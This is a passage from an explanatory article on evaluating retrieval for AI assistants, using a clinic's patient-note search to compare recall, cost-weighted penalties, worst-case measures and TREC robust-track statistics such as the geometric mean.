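P is the sum of the relevant passages' probabilities divided by k, N is the corresponding figure for the irrelevant ones, and S is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a set with one relevant passage with a probability of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones with 0.1 each, P is 0.18, N is 0.08 and UDCG is 0.54. If the four irrelevant passages have probabilities of 0.9 instead, N rises to 0.72 and UDCG falls to 0.49, while precision stays at 0.2.

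The researchers also chose the best five of 25 passages for each question, first by ordinary relevance labels and then by these probabilities. Both methods put every relevant passage ahead of every irrelevant one, but the second filled the remaining places with the least distracting passages. For Llama 3.3 70B, correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, while wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. The drop in wrong answers may matter more to a clinic. The second method needs access to a model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

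### Memories that do not resemble the query

Recall also depends on which queries the testers write. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied memories that should change an answer even though they look unrelated to the question. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but that fact appears in neither message, so a search that compares the two texts has no basis for connecting them.

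Their test, InMind, has 125 such tasks. The researchers inserted each fact into a LongMemEval history, followed it with 38 more sessions, and then asked two questions. The direct question asked for the fact ("What am I allergic to?"). The indirect one required the assistant to apply it. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. The searches in this table use the larger of two embedding models:

| System | Direct question right (%) | Fact retrieved for indirect question (%) | Indirect question right (%) |
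|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100 | 84.0 |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG, with up to 15 search steps | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Profile always in the prompt | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |

If tested only with direct questions, these memory systems would seem to work almost perfectly. The model usually had the knowledge to make the connection, as the first row shows, but it could use that knowledge only after the search had chosen the records. An embedding model with eight times as many dimensions retrieved the key fact more often in all six memory systems that Li and colleagues tested, but never more than 12% of the time.

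Searching repeatedly did not help either. When a cat owner asks about lilies for a centrepiece, the assistant will find out about the cat only if it first thinks of lilies being poisonous to cats and then searches for "cat". The profile in the last row avoids this problem because the assistant reads all of it before every answer. The profile is a text file of at most 200 lines that a model rewrites after each session.

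InMind shows that this failure occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. It discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the memory resembled the query too closely. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers. The scoring did not penalise needless warnings, so the best profile for a real assistant may be more selective than the test suggests.

The clinic's test also misses this problem. Query 9 asks about a penicillin allergy and query 10 asks for the dose of a blood thinner, so the wording of each points to the right note. A clinician who asks which antibiotic to give for a chest infection needs the allergy note just as much, but the question doesn't mention allergies. Testers should include such questions, with the allergy note marked as relevant, or put allergies in every prompt so that the assistant sees them without a search.

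### Facts that the assistant has but does not mention

The relevant fact can reach the model and still have no effect on the reply. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary companion for four months with 40 users and 1,872 sessions. They randomly assigned each session to one of seven memory arrangements, from a short summary of past conversations to the whole history. Accuracy on existing memory tests ranged from 19.7% with the summary to 70.1% with the whole history, but users' satisfaction ratings were practically the same in every arrangement.

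The researchers then examined 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation, and wrote 316 factual questions about what the user had in mind. With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of these questions correctly when asked directly, but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its ordinary replies to the users. Better retrieval could not have closed this gap, because no search was involved. For example, one user planned to relax with music the assistant had recommended. The assistant wished the user a peaceful moment without naming any of the music, but could list the artists when asked.

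The 7.9% figure exaggerates the problem, because a good reply doesn't need to include every fact. The researchers' example of an ideal reply about the music names just one of the recommended artists. They also used a fairer test, which was whether each reply showed any memory of the topic. GPT-4.1-mini passed this test 22.2% of the time with the whole history and 23.6% with only the summary. The newer GPT-5.5 passed 53.4% of the time with only the summary. Neither model improved consistently when it received more history.

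Successful replies were associated with higher satisfaction, by about half a standard deviation of a user's ratings. That comparison covers only 48 sessions, and other features of a session could explain the difference. The experiment on memory size is stronger evidence because the sessions were assigned at random, though it tested only what more history adds to a summary. Sumida and colleagues give good reason to test an assistant's ordinary replies as well as its answers to direct questions if it should bring up relevant facts unasked.

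### When the assistant searches several times

Recent assistants often search, read the results, reword the query and search again. Recall for one list then describes only part of what the model saw. A tester should compute it over the whole search:

Recall over the search = relevant records that appear in at least one list ÷ all relevant records

Suppose three notes record a patient's bad reactions to medicines, and an assistant's first search returns two of them. If its second search returns the third note and one of the first two, each search has a recall of 2/3, but their combined recall is 1. If the second search returns the same two notes as the first, the combined recall is only 2/3. The average recall of the two searches is 2/3 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the assistant found all three notes.

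Repeated results are common when an agent searches several times. *ITER* (2026) analyses 26,482 search sessions by an AI research agent that received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new in the second search, 6.6 in the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) therefore uses a version of NDCG that gives less credit for further evidence on a point that earlier results already cover. It also tests each retriever in two ways, by scoring a single ranked list and by having the same agent search with it under the same instructions and limits.

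An agent may not read everything that a search returns. *Question's Gambit* (2026) therefore measures recall separately for the documents that the searches returned, those that the agent saw at least as a preview, and those that it opened, read or cited. A drop in recall from returned to seen documents suggests that the system showed the agent too few results, while a drop from seen documents to those opened, read or cited suggests that the agent chose badly among them.

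Recall over a whole search can predict answers well. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares several agents on the same questions. On the 366 questions where only some agents found the key evidence, those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Because both groups faced the same questions, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the gap. Better agents may have been better at both searching and answering, but recall accounted for 56–60% of the stronger agents' advantage over the weakest.

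*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides a fixed document collection for hard research questions, and stronger retrievers led to more accurate answers from every agent tested. *Question's Gambit* reports that, for OpenAI's o3 on this collection, replacing keyword search with an embedding model raised recall of the evidence from 56.6% to 73.2% and answer accuracy from 50.8% to 66.3%.

The rank in any one list matters less when an agent can reword its query, since a document ranked 15th for one query may rank second for the next. The first list still matters a good deal. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests agents that look for papers likely to inspire new research. The first search supplied about two thirds of the correct papers that an agent saw, and about half of all the correct papers never appeared in any search. The agents also discarded good results. One agent left two correct papers out of its final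 list even though the retriever had ranked them first and fifth.

Recall over a search can rise simply because the agent reads more. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of documents seen for each query, along with precision, and warns against comparing results across set-ups in which that number differs. The number of searches is also informative, since a long search may mean that the agent is stuck. Agents usually need fewer searches with a good retriever, as *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) found for two agents. In *AgentIR* (2026), one agent averaged 25.9 searches with a retriever trained for use by agents, compared with 32.9 with keyword search. On questions that only some agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* answered correctly, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches on average.

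### What a gain in recall allows one to infer

A simple formula shows how much a better search should improve the answers. Let c be the share of questions for which all the needed evidence reaches the model, a<sub>1</sub> the answer accuracy on those questions and a<sub>0</sub> the accuracy on the others. Then

answer accuracy = c · a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − c) · a<sub>0</sub>

If c rises by Δ while a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>0</sub> stay the same, accuracy rises by Δ · (a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>). On the 366 questions where only some agents found the key evidence, a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub> was about 72 percentage points. At that rate, finding the evidence for ten more questions in every hundred would give about seven more correct answers.

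The formula also explains why EviCover's benefit was hard to detect. Its answers were at least partly correct for 89.5% of questions with complete evidence and 71.4% of the others, a difference of 18 points. But it delivered complete evidence for only two more of the 108 questions than the baseline did. The expected gain was therefore about a third of one question, which is far too small to measure, so the failure to find a gain is not evidence that complete evidence is useless.

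In the clinic's test, System B's Recall@5 is 1.0 and System A's is 0.8. If the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly with the right note and 10% without it, switching from System A to System B should raise accuracy from 74% to 90%. If the assistant guesses well enough to get 60% right without the note, the same gain in recall raises accuracy only from 84% to 90%.

A tester can rely on this prediction when the records, the questions, the answering model and the amount of text stay the same. A higher k can lower a<sub>1</sub>, as it did for the smaller Llama models. A stronger search may also lower a<sub>0</sub>, because the irrelevant records it returns tend to be closer to the topic and more misleading. The questions for which only the better search finds the relevant records may be harder to answer than the rest, and the formula would then overstate the gain. A gain on direct questions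 is also no reason to expect one on questions like InMind's.

The best check is to compare the final answers on questions where the two searches gave the model different records. When the records and their order are identical, any difference in the answers comes from variation between the model's runs.

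## Why are averages not enough when some failures are dangerous?

A mean gives every query the same weight, but some missed records do more harm than others. If an assistant fails to find a patient's penicillin allergy, the patient may receive penicillin, whereas if it fails to find their preferred pharmacy, someone has to look it up.

Suppose the clinic charges each system 100 points for missing the allergy note, 1 point for missing any other note and 0.1 points for each rank below first:

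| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed allergy note | 100 | 0 |
| Missed blood-thinner note | 1 | 0 |
| Notes ranked below first | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total cost | 101 | 0.8 |
| MRR | 0.80 | 0.67 |

System A has the higher MRR but more than 100 times the total penalty. The penalties are invented, so the clinic should check how much the result depends on them. System B would still win if the penalty for missing the allergy note were only 1 point, which would bring System A's total to 2. But that result would be fragile, since System A would win if the penalty for each rank below first were more than 0.25 points. With the allergy-note penalty at 100 points, the penalty per rank would have to be more than 12.6 points for System A to win.

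MRR and recall cannot reflect this difference because they weight all queries equally. A retriever that ranked the allergy and blood-thinner notes first but missed the pharmacy and the physiotherapist's name would score 0.8 on both measures, the same as System A, even though it would lose 2 points instead of 101.

Clinicians can supply more realistic penalties for errors. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultation cases, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. Ratings of appropriate or inappropriate actions differed by no more than two points 95.5% of the time. AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The study tested medical advice, not searches of patients'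 notes, but it suggests that specialists can grade harm fairly consistently.

A cost-weighted average is still an average, and it depends on its weights. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an AI agent's safety as

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a grave violation in 1% both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average, because the average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint.

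### Small rates and silent misses

A low miss rate can still produce regular misses when staff ask many questions. If each query independently has a 1% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss in n queries is

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

If a clinic's retrieval system has a 1% chance of a miss on each query, independent of the others, the chance of at least one miss reaches 50% after 69 queries and 87% after 200. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 queries, the clinic would need a miss rate of about 1 in 3,900.

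The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is often false. Suppose the 1% miss rate arises because the search always fails for 1% of patients and never for the rest. A clinician who asks 200 questions about one randomly chosen patient then has a 1% chance of encountering a miss, not 87%, but if the patient is in that 1%, all 200 searches fail. The average miss rate is 1% whether misses are independent or concentrated in a few patients.

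Misses are also hard to notice. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) compares them with hallucinations, which are statements that the patient's record does not support. A clinician can check a doubtful statement by following a link to its source, but there is no link to a note that the search didn't find. To be sure that nothing was missed, the clinician would have to read the whole record, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

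Roberts and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians for an ongoing study. All eight raised hallucinations as a concern, and none had thought seriously about missing information until the interviewer mentioned it. The sample is tiny, and Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of the harm such omissions cause. Their argument relies mainly on how hard omissions are to detect.

Finding the allergy record doesn't guarantee safety either. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, examined 137 cases in which one of two Gemini models chose a medicine listed in the patient's allergy field. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of them. A clinic should therefore test both whether the search returns the most important records and what the assistant does with them.

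### Failures that cluster in patients' records

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the notes of 68 patients at Stanford, and physicians checked them. The researchers scored each answer by fact recall, the share of the reference answer's facts that it included.

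The best tested combination of model and method had a fact recall of 0.78, so it left out more than a fifth of the expected facts. Invented facts were rare. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the statements.

Some of the methods gave the model the patient's latest notes without a search, and others searched the whole record. Their weaknesses differed:

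| How the model received the notes | Fall in recall when facts came from several encounters | Fall in recall when evidence was far back |
|---|---|---|
| Latest notes, as many as fit | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Latest notes, up to 180,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Keyword search | 0.14 | not significant |
| Embedding search | 0.13 | not significant |
| Agent that searched repeatedly | 0.20 | not significant |

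"Far back" means that the earliest supporting fact was more than 180,000 tokens before the question. Searching protected against failures when facts were far back, but did not help with questions that combined several encounters. For each model, average recall with embedding search was about the same as with the latest notes, or better, so a hospital comparing averages would learn little about which patients each method served badly.

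Recall also varied by topic. With as many of the latest notes as would fit, it was 0.76 for questions about imaging and 0.67 for questions about disease progression. Asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two earlier episodes linked to alcohol. It left out two more recent admissions at which the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, had been normal. Both episodes it reported were real, but the omission could have led to a wrong diagnosis.

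These scores combine search errors with reading errors, and Cahoon and colleagues did not weight the facts by clinical importance. The results therefore show where the omissions occurred but not which ones would do the most harm.

Patients who take many medicines may be another badly served group. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), language models listed the current medicines of 200 patients. The smaller models listed only about 7 to 10 medicines even when patients took more, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed nearly perfect. An average over all patients would understate the smaller models' danger to those taking fourteen medicines, who also have the largest number of possible drug interactions.

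Errors can also cluster in dangerous topics. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists, with 111 findings across 33 consultations. Reviewers rated 71 of these highly important. The scribes did not search patients' records, so this is only indirect evidence about retrieval, but it is a good reason to score allergy and medication queries separately.

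### Slices and untested topics

A slice is a group of queries that the tester scores separately. If slice i has an average score of μ<sub>i</sub> and makes up a share w<sub>i</sub> of the test, then

overall score = w<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>μ<sub>2</sub> + …

System A's Recall@5 is 1 on the clinic's eight routine queries and 0 on the two critical ones, about the allergy and the blood thinner. Its overall recall therefore equals the share of routine queries in the test, which is 0.8 here. If the testers had made 98% of the queries routine, recall would have been 0.98, and with no critical queries it would have been 1. Scoring the two kinds of query separately would have shown the clinic the failure in any test that included both.

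*Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show why a larger test may not help. If the share of queries in each slice differs between the test and real use, the average is wrong by the sum of each difference multiplied by that slice's score. Adding queries in the same proportions makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this error.

The researchers, who work at Scale AI, examined NFCorpus, a public collection of about 3,600 medical documents with 323 test queries. A language model extracted the main concepts from each document, and an algorithm grouped related concepts into 326 clusters. The researchers then assigned the queries to clusters and found that 182 clusters had none. In a separate count, they found 26 clusters that held 17.3% of the documents but received only 1.1% of the queries. One of these, on immune cells, had 122 documents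 and a single query.

Other topics received far more attention. Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026), in *Coverage Not Averages*, a blog post about the same work, report that a cluster on tumour biology accounted for roughly 30% of all queries. A developer could raise the average by improving searches about tumours while searches about other topics stayed poor. In a similar case described in the post, Scale's engineers tuned a system until it did very well on a test they had built with a customer, then found that the test did not represent the questions people actually asked.

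Retrieval may work well or badly on an untested topic. When the researchers wrote new queries for neglected clusters, searches did fairly well on cancer cell lines but much worse on statistical methods, a difference the original test could not have shown.

The weighting can also change which system wins. The researchers compared embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere on 1,000 resampled versions of the NFCorpus test. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the comparisons when every query counted equally and 63.3% when every cluster counted equally.

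Weighting clusters equally measures harm no better than weighting queries equally. Document counts are a poor guide too, because the only mention of a patient's penicillin allergy may be in one short note among hundreds. The clinic should use the clusters to find topics that its testers overlooked, and let clinicians decide which slices are dangerous. A slice with only a few queries also gives an uncertain score, so dangerous slices may need more queries than their share of everyday use.

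### Blind spots for particular names

Results broken down by topic can still hide a failure that affects a single drug, person or place. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for such blind spots in embedding searches. They used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages as records and the opening paragraphs of related pages as queries. For example, a query built from the page on Romanesque architecture should find the record for a church linked to that style.

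Each search ranked a target against 799 pages that had no direct link to the query, and it succeeded if the target was in the top 50. A target's retrieval probability score is the share of its related queries that succeed. Contriever, a widely used embedding model, averaged only about 11%, compared with about 6% for a random ordering.

The researchers trained small models to predict a target's score from its vector alone, before running any searches. Across eight embedding models, the correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, so the misses were not random. If an embedding model represents a drug's name poorly, a search may therefore miss it for one clinician after another, and rewording the query slightly may not help.

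Related Wikipedia pages are unusual queries, and some of the links between them are loose, so the low scores probably exaggerate how often people's questions fail. The predictions were still useful in more ordinary tests, where adding short background passages to documents that mentioned the high-risk names raised NDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points across three benchmarks. A clinic could run a similar check by searching for every drug and allergy in its records by name and listing those the search often misses.

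### Harm from what the search returns

A search that finds every relevant record can still do harm by also returning the wrong thing. The risk is greatest when an agent searches for tools (software functions it can run), because a tool may delete a file or move money. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) graded 6,108 tools from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical) and measured how many of the top five results were graded 3 or higher.

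A retrieval system can improve on ranking measures while offering an agent more dangerous tools. On a test with 1,000 queries, an ordinary embedding search had an NDCG@5 of 0.429 and an MRR of 0.499. Of the tools in its top five results, 17.6% were risky and 7.8% had a risk grade of 4 or 5. Adding a second model trained to reorder the results by relevance raised NDCG@5 to 0.558 and MRR to 0.614, but it also raised the share of risky tools to 18.8% and the share graded 4 or 5 to 9.7%.

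The grades are approximate. Three language models assigned most of them from short descriptions, and a human expert who independently graded 150 tools gave exactly the same grade for 60% of them. The researchers also counted tools the agent could have run, not harm it caused. A small rise in risky results may therefore mean little by itself, but the experiment shows that relevance scores cannot replace a count of dangerous results.

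For the clinic, the equivalent danger is retrieving another patient's allergy note or a dose that no longer applies. Testers can penalize either error when it appears in the top k, just as they penalize a missing note.

### Average utility or the worst off?

If the clinic could agree on a penalty for every error, it could choose the system with the lowest average penalty. Diaz argues that even this choice depends on a moral view. Comparing systems by their mean score follows average utilitarianism, in which the best arrangement has the highest average benefit, however that benefit is shared. Rawls's difference principle instead ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off person does. Rawls argued that people would choose this principle if they did not know which position they would occupy.

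In Diaz's example, one system gives three users scores of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.3. The first has the higher mean, 0.33 against 0.30, but the second is better for the worst-off user, so no rule for choosing between systems can always favour both the higher mean and the better worst case. Diaz suggests that the mean suits a company that wants to maximise engagement, while the worst case matters more to a service that seeks to give everyone equal access, as many librarians' codes of ethics require.

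The clinic does not have to choose between these views for its original ten queries, because System B has both a lower average cost and a better worst reciprocal rank (1/3, compared with 0 for System A). The views conflict if allergy questions are very rare. System B costs an average of 0.05 points more than System A on the eight routine queries, but 99.8 points less on the allergy query. Excluding the blood thinner query, the two systems cost about the same if staff ask 2,000 routine questions for every allergy question. If allergy questions are rarer still, System A has the lower average cost.

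A utilitarian who accepts these penalties should prefer System A, because the small savings in effort for routine users together outweigh one missed allergy. A follower of Rawls would object that no number of slightly quicker pharmacy searches can justify leaving one patient in danger. The utilitarian can reply that 100 points was too low a penalty for a possible death, but then whoever chooses the penalty decides the moral question before anyone calculates the average.

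Rawls's argument is also open to doubt, because people who did not know their position might reasonably accept a small risk of a bad result in exchange for a better average. Accepting that risk is easier to defend when the bad result is a wasted search than when it is a severe allergic reaction. It is also easier to defend when the people at risk have agreed to it, but patients seldom choose the search system their clinic uses.

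Real systems also rank differently under the two principles. Diaz compared rankings by mean score with rankings by leximin, the worst-first rule that lexirecall also uses. Among the systems submitted to three TREC evaluations, one that came 6th by mean score fell to 36th under leximin, and another rose from 31st to 9th.

### Outliers and faulty labels

The lowest score in a test may come from a query that no system could answer. Diaz reports that 83% of the systems in one 2021 TREC evaluation tied on their worst NDCG@10, because most systems score 0 on at least one query. Leximin leaves far fewer ties. In another evaluation, 54 of 110 systems tied on their worst score, but only 2 tied under leximin.

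Leximin can still let one odd query decide the result. If one system scores 0.1 on each of three queries and another scores 0.25, 0.25 and 0, leximin ranks the first higher because the second failed on one query. Diaz suggests a smoothed version that compares averages of several low scores. If each system's two lowest scores are averaged, the second system wins by 0.125 to 0.1.

Leximin also ranks systems the same way as the mean when every query is either a hit or a total miss, because both favor the system with fewer misses. A clinic that passes five notes to its assistant and measures hit rate@5 therefore needs to score types of query separately, or penalize some misses more than others, to distinguish a missed allergy from a missed pharmacy.

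Labelling errors are harder to deal with because they tend to collect among the lowest scores. In NFCorpus, Klearman and colleagues found poor results for queries such as "Arkansas". The official labels marked studies carried out there as relevant, but the documents never mentioned the place, so no search of the text could reasonably have found them. Queries such as "Raw Food Diet Myths" scored just as badly, at about 0.14 on NDCG@10. There, the query used everyday language while the documents used scientific terms, which is a real retrieval failure that members of the public might meet often.

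A reference answer can also be too narrow. Cahoon and colleagues took 100 of their questions and asked physicians to check other ways of interpreting them. For 87, they found at least one more valid interpretation with its own answer. Scoring each response against whichever valid answer it matched best raised average fact recall by 0.12. The best and worst systems stayed the same, but one in the middle moved from 10th to 4th. Serious omissions remained even with this scoring.

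These errors are a reason to inspect the worst results. A tester can read twenty failed queries in an afternoon and separate faulty labels from real misses. The same faulty labels also affect averages, where they are harder to notice. The tester should also inspect some successful queries, because correcting only the labels behind failures will inflate the score.

### What protection can cost

Taken literally, the difference principle can favour a useless system. Suppose one retriever ranks the right note first for nine of the clinic's queries but misses the preferred pharmacy, while another ranks the right note tenth every time. The second has the better worst-case reciprocal rank, 0.1 against 0, so it wins under the difference principle. But if the assistant reads only the first five notes, it never sees the right one with the second retriever. The problem is partly the score, which is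 lower for a missed pharmacy than for an allergy note at rank 10.

Protection has drawbacks in practice too. Li and colleagues tried to reduce the number of risky tools by subtracting a penalty for predicted risk from each tool's relevance score. A stricter version also shared scores among related tools and applied rules that normally allowed only one risky tool in the top five.

| Ranking method | NDCG@5 | Risky tools in the top five (%) | Queries needing a risky tool that got one (%) |
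|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.558 | 18.8 | 66.0 |
| With a risk penalty | 0.551 | 13.8 | 50.6 |
| With the penalty, score sharing and rules | 0.522 | 7.3 | 39.7 |

The penalty barely changed the average relevance score. But among queries that needed a risky tool, the share that received a suitable one fell by 15 points, and the rules lowered it further. Because most queries needed no risky tool, the average understated how much the safety measures hurt retrieval, just as it had understated the danger.

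In reply to the objection that worst-case evaluation sacrifices everyday performance, Diaz says testers should use it alongside the mean. The clinic could first reject any system that misses too many allergy notes, then choose the one with the best average from those that remain. This gives up less everyday performance than ranking systems by their single worst query, and it makes explicit which failures the clinic won't accept for the sake of convenience.

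It also needs a limit on false warnings, which can themselves be dangerous. In one chest pain consultation in *One note in three*, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but an AI scribe wrote down a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

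## Which statistics describe the worst failures?

Statistics for the worst results differ in how many queries they use. The lowest score in a test comes from one query, the mean of the worst 20% uses a fifth of the queries, and a geometric mean uses all of them. A statistic that uses fewer queries describes the worst failures more directly, but chance affects it more.

### The TREC robust track

TREC ran a "robust" track from 2003 to 2005 to find search methods that give reasonable results for every query. Voorhees (2003) explained why in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track*: "Users remember abject failures." A few such failures can make a user distrust a system and stop using it, but they hardly affect an average over many queries.

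The first year's results supported this concern. Voorhees reports in *Overview of TREC 2004* that tuning systems for a better average improved results on queries they already handled well, sometimes at the expense of the worst ones. Pseudo-relevance feedback, a common technique, can have this effect. It takes words from the top results of a first search and adds them to the query for a second. This helps if some of those results are relevant, but on the worst queries none of them are. The best systems in 2004 took their extra words from the web instead.

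One of the track's two original measures of poor performance is the percentage of queries with no relevant document in the top ten. This is the total-miss rate at k = 10, or 100% minus the hit rate@10.

The other is the area under the worst quarter. The tester sorts a system's scores from lowest to highest, then averages the lowest one, the lowest two and so on, up to the lowest quarter. Diaz writes the measure as the mean of those averages:

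area = (M<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub> + … + M<sub>m</sub>) ÷ m

where M<sub>j</sub> is the mean of the j lowest scores and m is a quarter of the number of queries, rounded down. The lowest score counts most because it enters every average. A total miss can still be outweighed, though. In an example from Diaz with eight queries, one system's two lowest scores are 0.05 and 0.10, and another's are 0 and 0.30. The areas are 0.0625 and 0.075, so the second system scores higher despite failing completely on one query.

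#### How stable the measures were

Both measures proved unreliable in tests of the usual size. Voorhees (2004), in *Measuring ineffectiveness*, explains that scores on the worst queries are small by definition, which makes them hard to distinguish from the noise in any retrieval test. The margin of error was large compared with the differences between real systems.

The 2004 track therefore used 249 queries instead of 100, and 14 groups submitted 110 sets of results. The proceedings, *The Thirteenth Text REtrieval Conference, TREC 2004*, edited by Voorhees and Buckland, contain estimates of how often a comparison of two systems would put them in the wrong order. Mean average precision (MAP), the average of average precision over all queries, serves as the yardstick:

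| Measure | Error with 50 queries (%) | Error with 100 queries (%) | Error with 124 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Precision in the top ten | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean of average precision | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Area under the worst quarter | 10.6 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Queries with nothing relevant in the top ten | 14.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

These figures treat two systems as tied if their scores differ by less than 5%. A tester can reduce the errors by requiring a larger difference, but then few comparisons identify a better system. With 50 queries, one system must miss at least 11 more than the other to keep the error rate for total misses below 5%. Only 3.8% of comparisons between the submitted results reached that difference. With 124 queries, the required difference was 13 misses, and 16.3% of comparisons reached it.

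The area under the worst quarter did better and, with 124 queries, gave a clear result in 68.8% of comparisons. But that quarter contains 31 queries, so the measure also covers some that went only moderately badly.

Voorhees concluded that the count of total misses is too coarse to be useful without a very large number of queries. That is a sound objection to using the count to rank research systems that perform similarly. For a clinic, though, the number of allergy questions that reach the model without the allergy note has an obvious meaning, and no steadier statistic can replace it, so the clinic should keep the count and write more queries.

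#### Difficult queries are hard to predict

The 2004 track also asked each system to rank the queries by predicted performance, from best to worst. The track compared this ranking with the actual one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The best prediction reached 0.62, and 14 of the 110 predictions were worse than chance, so systems of that time could not reliably warn a user that a search was about to fail.

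A query that is hard in one store may not be hard in another. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2006) reports that when 50 queries known to be difficult were run on a different collection, their relative difficulty changed. A clinic that keeps a list of difficult queries should therefore recheck it after importing many new notes.

### The geometric mean

Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, introduced a third measure, which replaces the ordinary mean with the geometric mean:

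geometric mean = (s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

where s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores on the n queries. Multiplying the scores makes proportional changes matter instead of absolute ones. Suppose a system's score doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 on one query and falls from 0.40 to 0.38 on another. The ordinary mean stays at 0.21, but the geometric mean rises from 0.089 to 0.123.

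Three sets of results from 2004 show the effect on real systems:

| Results | MAP | Geometric mean | Area under the worst quarter | Nothing relevant in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pircRB04td2 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.047 | 4 |
| uogRobLWR10 | 0.320 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 11 |
| NLPR04clus10 | 0.306 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 8 |

The second system has a higher MAP than the third but a lower geometric mean. It did extremely well on many queries and extremely badly on many others, while the third had fewer queries at either extreme. The two systems had almost the same precision in the top ten (0.448 and 0.449), so a tester who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the difference.

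The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean, and the gap tends to grow as scores become more uneven. In NIST's *Robust track results* for 2005, a system from Johns Hopkins University had a MAP of 0.153 and a geometric mean of 0.061, or 40% of its MAP. A system from the University of Massachusetts had a MAP of 0.332 and a geometric mean of 0.206, or 62%. Reporting both means is a simple way to show how uneven a system's results are.

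The error rates above show that the geometric mean is also much steadier than the other two measures of poor performance, and the 2005 track made it the main measure. It is steadier at least partly because it uses every query, but this also means that good results can still make up for bad ones. Diaz compares a system that scores 0.25 on each of three queries with one that scores 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The second has the higher geometric mean, 0.45 against 0.25, although its worst score is lower.

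#### The value given to a zero

A single score of 0 makes the whole product 0. Voorhees avoided this by adding 0.00001 to every score before the calculation and subtracting it afterward. Diaz raised only scores below 0.00001 to that value, which gives almost the same result.

The choice of that small number can decide which system wins. On the clinic's queries, average precision is the same as reciprocal rank. If each of System A's two missing notes scores ε (a small positive number), then

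System A's geometric mean = (1<sup>8</sup> × ε<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> = ε<sup>0.2</sup>

System B has no missing notes, so its geometric mean doesn't depend on ε:

System B's geometric mean = (1<sup>4</sup> × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> × (1/3)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.61

| Score for a missing note (ε) | Rank with the same score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
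| 0.01 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.083 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.091 | 11 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

System B wins by a wide margin if a missing note counts as rank 100 or worse. But a tester could reasonably count it as rank 11, just below the end of a ten-note list, in which case System A wins narrowly. Fuhr's mean rank had the same problem.

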